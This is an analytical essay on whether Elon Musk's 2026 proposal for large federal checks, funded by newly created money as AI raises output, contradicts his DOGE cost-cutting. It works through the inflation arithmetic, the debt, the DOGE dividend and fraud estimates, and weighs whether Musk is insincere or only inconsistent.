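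### How DOGE ended

DOGE's temporary organization closed on July 4, 2026, the end date set in Trump's original order, and an official DOGE account announced that day that its formal mission was over. The order did not abolish the permanent office, the US DOGE Service, which Trump had created by renaming an existing technology unit in the White House.

DOGE had slowed long before then. Musk left at the end of May 2025. The last cancellation on the Wall of Receipts dates from October 2025, and DOGE last updated the page on January 1, 2026. GAO made one recommendation, that the page clearly warn readers about the problems with its data, and still lists it as open.

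DOGE reported saving more than the $150 billion that Musk had promised the Cabinet, though he had promised that amount for fiscal 2026 alone. In December 2025, Musk called DOGE "somewhat successful." He said it had stopped a lot of wasteful funding, but that he would not do it again and would have worked on his companies instead.

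## Does the call for checks contradict the DOGE cuts?

The checks and the cuts are compatible if the checks start only after AI has made the economy far more productive. Musk has not set that condition, and he offers the checks as a remedy for unemployment, which could come years before those productivity gains. But he was already predicting a universal high income while he ran DOGE, so he did not simply change his mind after leaving.

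### The charge

On February 11, 2025, Musk stood beside Trump in the Oval Office and cited a deficit of about $2 trillion. He said, "if we don't do something about that deficit, the country is headed for bankruptcy", according to the Greek news site Proto Thema (2025). Dawn's *Musk, with Trump at White House, says US will go ‘bankrupt’* (2025) reports that he called spending cuts "not optional".

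Fourteen months later he recommended federal checks. At $36,000 per adult, they would cost $9.7 trillion a year, more than the federal budget and nearly five times the deficit he had warned about.

Barrington makes the charge most directly, in an article whose summary says the checks contradict Musk's "DOGE cost-cutting crusade". In the article itself, though, Barrington writes that the reversal is "more complicated than that", because Musk is describing an economy that doesn't exist yet.

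The House progressives who spoke to Semafor in April 2026 questioned motives more than logic. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York doubted that technology billionaires would pay the taxes needed to fund the payments, "which would have to target AI". Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, who has introduced a bill for a basic income pilot, said of the billionaires' support, "I don’t think it’s out of charity. It’s out of business." Semafor reported that Musk's role at DOGE had "poisoned the well" among many Democrats.

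Musk's remarks about creating money also seem to conflict. In March 2025 he complained that government computers "just send money out of nothing", Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2026 he said the government could fund the checks by creating money in a database. But the two remarks may be about different things, since one fund manager told Fortune that the 2025 complaint might have been about bad bookkeeping.

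The call for checks is harder to reconcile with what Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, that federal officials have little reason to stop fraud because "the government just prints more money". Two months later he argued that growth in the money supply would do no harm if AI produced enough goods. If printing money makes officials careless about fraud, a program funded with new money should make them more careless.

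Musk expressed both views in a single session, though. Two days after the Oval Office appearance, he spoke by video to a conference of government leaders in Dubai. Saseendran (2025), in *Elon Musk asks US to ‘delete all agencies, mind its own business’*, reports that he urged the United States to "delete entire agencies" and predicted that robots would bring "a sort of universal high-income situation". He did not mention government checks in the passage Saseendran quotes, so the 2026 proposal went further.

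### Are the checks meant for a later economy?

Musk could argue that the checks don't contradict the DOGE cuts because they suit different economic conditions. On this view, the government should cut spending while it borrows heavily to buy scarce goods, and send checks once robots make more than people can buy.

Musk has applied the same theory of inflation to both the cuts and the checks. In Dubai he said the economy might grow by 4% or 5% while government spending fell by about $1 trillion, so there would be no inflation from 2025 to 2026. In 2026 he again compared output with money, but he now expected output to grow so fast that the government could create money instead of saving it.

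In November 2025, Musk told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that output would probably be growing faster than the money supply in "three years or less", which means by late 2028, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). On his own reasoning, large checks funded with new money would add to inflation if they started today.

The checks could still add to inflation in 2028. Suppose the money supply is growing by 6% a year without any checks, and output starts growing by 7%. Output is then growing faster than money, as Musk predicted, but the gap leaves room for only 1% more money. At today's money supply, that is $235 billion, or about $870 for each adult. A $36,000 check for each adult would require a gap about 40 times as wide.

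Musk could remove most of the contradiction by saying that the checks should start small and grow only as the gap between output and the money supply widens. He has not said this. But he also expects AI to take over office work very soon, and an office worker who loses her job in 2027 would need a check before the date when he expects output to outgrow the money supply.

### Did DOGE buy time for AI?

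Patel asked Musk what the point of the DOGE cuts had been if AI and robots were going to produce double-digit growth within years. Musk said that waste and fraud are bad in any economy, and that he had hoped to "slow down the bankruptcy of the United States" long enough for AI and robots to solve the debt problem. Without AI and robots, he said, the country was "1000% going to go bankrupt".

This explanation is the best reply to the charge of contradiction, because it makes the cuts and the abundance parts of the same plan. The government has to stay solvent until the abundance arrives. The explanation might look like an excuse because Musk gave it after he had left DOGE, but he had already made both halves of the argument in a single week of February 2025, when he warned in Washington of bankruptcy and told an audience in Dubai to expect near-limitless output.

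He was also right to worry about interest. It cost $1.22 trillion in fiscal 2025, Fortune reports, and $1.36 trillion in fiscal 2026. As he often points out, that is more than the military budget.

DOGE gave AI very little extra time to raise output, however. The deficit is now $1.99 trillion a year, so even if all $215 billion of DOGE's claimed savings were real, they would cover about 39 days of it. The plan made sense at the $2 trillion a year Musk first promised to cut, which would have removed the deficit and could have given AI many years to raise output.

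The other half of the plan is that AI will make the debt manageable. Musk expects prices to fall, which the Miami Herald points out would increase the burden of existing debt. For the government, that burden depends on how its debt compares with national income in dollars. The table keeps the debt at $40 trillion and assumes that each dollar changes hands as often as it does now.

| Economy | Prices | GDP in dollars | Debt as a share of GDP |
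|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | $32 trillion | 124% |
| Ten times the output, same amount of money | 90% lower | $32 trillion | 124% |
| Ten times the output, five times the money | About half | About $160 trillion | 25% |

In the second row, the country is ten times as productive, but the debt is no easier to repay because total income in dollars has not changed. AI would shrink the debt relative to income only if the money supply grew too, and checks funded with new money would be one way to make it grow. On this view, the checks could help finish the work DOGE started on the debt, though Musk has not made that argument.

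The third row leaves out the interest the Federal Reserve would owe on more than $90 trillion of new bank reserves unless interest rates fell to about zero. Kamath suggested that rates would fall that far and that the debt would then be a smaller problem. Musk agreed that this was most likely.

If the government can safely create $9.7 trillion a year for checks, it can also create the money to pay its bondholders and avoid bankruptcy. Musk can defend both the cuts and the checks only by saying that creating so much money is dangerous now but will be safe later. Both defenses therefore depend on how soon AI raises output.

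### Can a small government send large checks?

Musk preferred cash to programs long before DOGE. In July 2020, during the pandemic, he opposed another stimulus package from Congress. Digital Trends (2020) reports that he still supported a universal basic income but objected to the legislation that came with the payments. He wrote that giving people money lets them decide what they need, whereas legislation is a "blunt tool" that creates "self-serving special interests". According to Republic World (2020), he added that if there had to be a stimulus, it should be "direct payments to consumers".

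Critics were already accusing Musk of inconsistency. Business Insider's *Bernie Sanders slams Tesla CEO Elon Musk* (2020) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called him a "hypocrite" for opposing the package. But Musk was applying the principle that the government should give people money and leave the choices to them, and he has kept to it fairly well since then.

Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek supported a basic income, and Charles Murray would abolish most welfare programs to pay for one. They distinguished between a government that moves a lot of money and one that employs a lot of officials. Sending everyone the same check doesn't require caseworkers to judge who deserves help or contractors to deliver services. Someone who accepts this distinction could close agencies in 2025 and send checks in 2026 without contradiction.

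Cutting federal staff would not save enough to pay for the checks, though. Dismissing every federal civilian employee would free only about $1,500 a year for each adult. Murray's plan would save far more because it would also end the benefits themselves. Musk has not said that his checks would replace any benefit.

Whether the checks are compatible with small government also depends on their size. Murray proposed $10,000 a year. Checks of $36,000, on top of existing programs, would raise federal spending from about 23% of GDP to 53%. A government that spent that much would be hard to call small, even if it had few employees.

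Musk told Patel that government is "the biggest and worst corporation" and might use AI and robots to suppress the population. He said the best protection was to limit its powers. A federal check that most people lived on would add to those powers. If Congress fixed an unconditional payment in law, officials would have less discretion than a welfare office has, but Congress could still change the law.

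### Did DOGE target waste or benefits?

If DOGE targeted only waste and fraud, Musk could support both the cuts and the checks without any theory about the future, because wanting to help the poor doesn't require defending payments to criminals.

Musk made his most disputed statement on this in a March 10, 2025, interview with Larry Kudlow on Fox Business. He said that most federal spending goes to entitlements, which are programs such as Social Security and Medicare that pay everyone who qualifies, and called this "the big one to eliminate". According to PolitiFact, Democrats were alarmed that he used the word "eliminate" when talking about entitlements.

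The full sentence supports a milder reading. The White House's *President Trump Will Always Protect Social Security, Medicare* (2025) quotes it as beginning with "the waste and fraud in entitlement spending" and promises that the administration will not cut benefits. But the Washington Examiner's *Trump will 'protect' entitlements despite Musk's elimination talk* reports that Musk had called Social Security a "Ponzi scheme" earlier that month. A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The phrase did not reassure people who live on pensions, although someone can dislike how a pension system is funded without wanting to cut pensions.

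The larger problem is the amount. Musk told Kudlow that the waste and fraud came to between $500 billion and $700 billion a year. The White House cited a GAO estimate that fraud costs taxpayers up to $521 billion a year, most of it in entitlement programs.

Its figures for individual programs are much lower. Social Security made about $72 billion in improper payments from 2015 to 2022, or roughly $10 billion a year, and Medicare and Medicaid made more than $140 billion in such payments in 2024. Improper payments include honest mistakes and missing paperwork as well as fraud.

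When Patel asked Musk about the gap, Musk replied that nobody would believe the government is more than 90% efficient, and that 10% of a $7.5 trillion budget is $750 billion. Patel rightly called this a strange way to estimate fraud, since the result depends entirely on the assumed percentage. Musk also said that PayPal, which he helped to build, had managed with great effort to hold fraud to about 1% of payments. At that rate, the federal figure would be $75 billion.

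Musk is proudest of a simple DOGE reform that required Treasury payments to carry a code linking them to a decision by Congress and a comment explaining their purpose. He told both Kamath and Patel that this probably saves $100 billion to $200 billion a year, though he told Kamath the figure was a guess. The codes should make payments easier to audit, but they save money only if somebody then finds and stops a bad payment.

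Even if DOGE had stopped the whole $521 billion a year, the money would have come to about $1,930 a year for each adult, too little to fund a high income.

DOGE's deepest cuts also affected people who depended on the money. In the July interview with The Economist, Zanny Minton Beddoes told Musk that people die when funding for HIV drugs stops overnight. He insisted that nobody had died because of the cuts, that the funding had moved to the State Department, and that private donors such as the Gates Foundation could have stepped in. USAID managed about $40 billion a year, so the $50 billion he said the foundation has would have covered that for about 15 months.

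The economist Paul Krugman disagrees with Musk about deaths from the DOGE cuts. In *Elon Musk, the New Hero of Populism*, Krugman (2026) links to a page from Harvard's school of public health and writes that the cuts have already led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. If that is even roughly right, the cuts went well beyond waste. But most of those people lived abroad, and a US high income would probably not have covered them. Musk can fairly say that DOGE did not reduce anyone's pension in the United States.

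### The DOGE dividend

Musk had a chance to combine cuts with checks in February 2025. James Fishback, who runs the investment firm Azoria Partners, proposed on X that the government send taxpayers 20% of DOGE's savings. Musk answered that he would "check with the president". A day later Trump said "I love it", and told an investment conference that his administration was considering giving 20% of the savings to citizens and using another 20% to pay down debt. Hetzner (2025), in *Trump backs Musk proposal to return billions of dollars in DOGE savings*, reports that Musk supported the idea and called it a dividend.

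Fishback's figure of $5,000 per household was based on Musk's original target of $2 trillion in savings. A fifth of that is $400 billion, which would be divided among the roughly 79 million households that pay income tax (Rugaber and Wiseman, 2025, *Users on Musk’s X want to use DOGE savings*). The table repeats the calculation for smaller savings.

| Savings | One fifth | Check per household |
|---|---|---|
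| $2 trillion (Musk's first target) | $400 billion | $5,060 |
| $500 billion (Fishback's cautious example) | $100 billion | $1,270 |
| $215 billion (what DOGE finally claimed) | $43 billion | $540 |
| $55 billion (what DOGE claimed in February 2025) | $11 billion | $140 |
| $9 billion (what Congress took back in July 2025) | $1.8 billion | $23 |

The last row is the strictest measure because it counts only money that agencies can no longer spend on something else. Fishback wanted CBO to determine DOGE's savings. GAO could later confirm little of those savings, so CBO's figure might have been far below $215 billion.

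The dividend would have left out the roughly 40% of Americans who pay no income tax. It was almost the reverse of a universal high income, because the checks would have gone to people who earned enough to owe income tax and not to a worker who lost her job to AI and earned nothing all year. Fishback described the payment as restitution to taxpayers for wasted money and hoped it would encourage people to report waste in their communities.

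Economists also disagreed then about whether the checks would cause inflation. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said they would not raise prices, because the government would otherwise have spent the same money. Ernie Tedeschi of the Yale Budget Lab thought more checks were the last thing the economy needed while unemployment was low. Elaine Kamarck, who worked on cutting government waste in the Clinton administration, expected no inflation because there would be almost no money to hand out. Hassett's argument does not apply to Musk's 2026 plan, because the money in that plan is new.

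Barrington thinks the dividend makes the call for checks "less abrupt than it initially appears". The dividend does show that Musk didn't object to mailing people money while he was cutting budgets. But it also had a clear source of funds, which the later proposal lacks. The money would have come from people who lost federal jobs, contracts or aid.

Even the full $215 billion, split equally among all adults, would have given each a one-time payment of about $800, equal to eight days of a $36,000 annual income.

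### Could a smaller government run the program?

Sending the checks would be relatively easy, since the government sent payments to most households during the pandemic. A payment that goes to everyone also needs no proof of income, disability or job loss, which would remove many of the chances for fraud that Musk complains about.

To pay everyone an income, the government would need an accurate list of who is alive, who lives in the country and where to send the money. Musk told Patel that Social Security's records list 20 million people over the age of 115 as living, but he said only that some of them were receiving benefits. Rugaber and Wiseman report that claims of tens of millions of dead people collecting benefits have been disproven. If Musk's count is correct, though, sending $36,000 a year to everyone the records list as alive would include $720 billion a year for dead people.

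Fraud would also cost more in total because the program would be so large. If thieves took 1% of $9.7 trillion, the rate PayPal struggled to reach, they would get $97 billion a year. The checks would therefore make better payment records, like those DOGE wanted, more useful, so this part of DOGE's work fits Musk's later proposal well.

The staff cuts fit the call for checks less well. The Social Security Administration, which knows more about paying Americans every month than any other agency, planned to cut about an eighth of its staff. A universal program would need more people to correct wrong death records and trace stolen checks. The Serbian magazine Vreme cites reports that DOGE-era layoffs included key people whom the government later had to rehire. Krugman writes of a "serious degradation of government functioning", a broad judgment that is probably truer of some agencies than others.

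Collecting taxes takes more skill than sending checks. If taxes paid for the checks, officials would have to value private companies, trace profits moved abroad and argue with the best tax lawyers in the country. If they collected just 1% less than the current $5.4 trillion, the government would lose $54 billion a year, more than the $40 billion it might save by cutting its workforce by a tenth.

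Musk would probably answer that AI can do this work and, by his forecast, soon will. But he had little faith in the government itself. In September 2025, seven months before he wanted it to provide everyone's income, he told the All-In podcast that the government is "basically unfixable", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025).

### Who helps people before abundance arrives?

Musk's replies are more convincing for the 2030s than for the next few years. Until robots make goods cheap, the government will have to pay for help through taxes or borrowing, or rely on existing programs. Musk has backed no tax for this purpose and has warned that borrowing leads to bankruptcy, and Congress has cut Medicaid and food stamps.

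The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* raised this problem in 2025, while Congress was still debating those cuts. It argues that even if AI creates great wealth, only governments can enact a basic income, and they need broad political support to do it. It adds that most trials have paid about $1,000 a month or less and were meant to help people find better work, not to replace work permanently. A country that was reducing help for poor people looked unlikely to start paying everyone a comfortable income.

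Musk opposed the budget law because of the deficit, not to protect the safety net until the high income was ready.

### Inconsistent or insincere?

A contradiction between Musk's call for checks and the DOGE cuts would not show that he is lying about either, because people often sincerely hold conflicting views.

There is decent evidence that Musk sincerely supports both the checks and the cuts. In 2020, when he had no budget cuts to make up for, he said he favored a basic income, and in 2025 he predicted a high income when doing so did nothing to help DOGE. He also publicly criticized Trump's budget bill while the two were still allies. Fortune (2025) quotes him as "disappointed" that the bill would increase the deficit, which is consistent with a real fear of the debt.

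The evidence that Musk is insincere is mostly what he has left out. He has not named an amount, date or payer for the checks, and until he does, promising them costs him nothing. The promise could also calm people whose jobs his companies may replace, as Scott Santens suspects. This is a reason to doubt Musk, but a sincere optimist who dislikes detail would leave out these details too.

Ocasio-Cortez's question, whether technology billionaires will accept taxes to fund the payments, is more useful than a guess about motives because we could observe the answer. Ilhan Omar, a Minnesota Democrat who has sponsored her own basic income pilot bill, told Semafor "Welcome on board" and said it was important for people like Musk and Altman to join the effort. She could start by asking Musk to endorse a bill that specifies the payment amount and the tax that would fund it.
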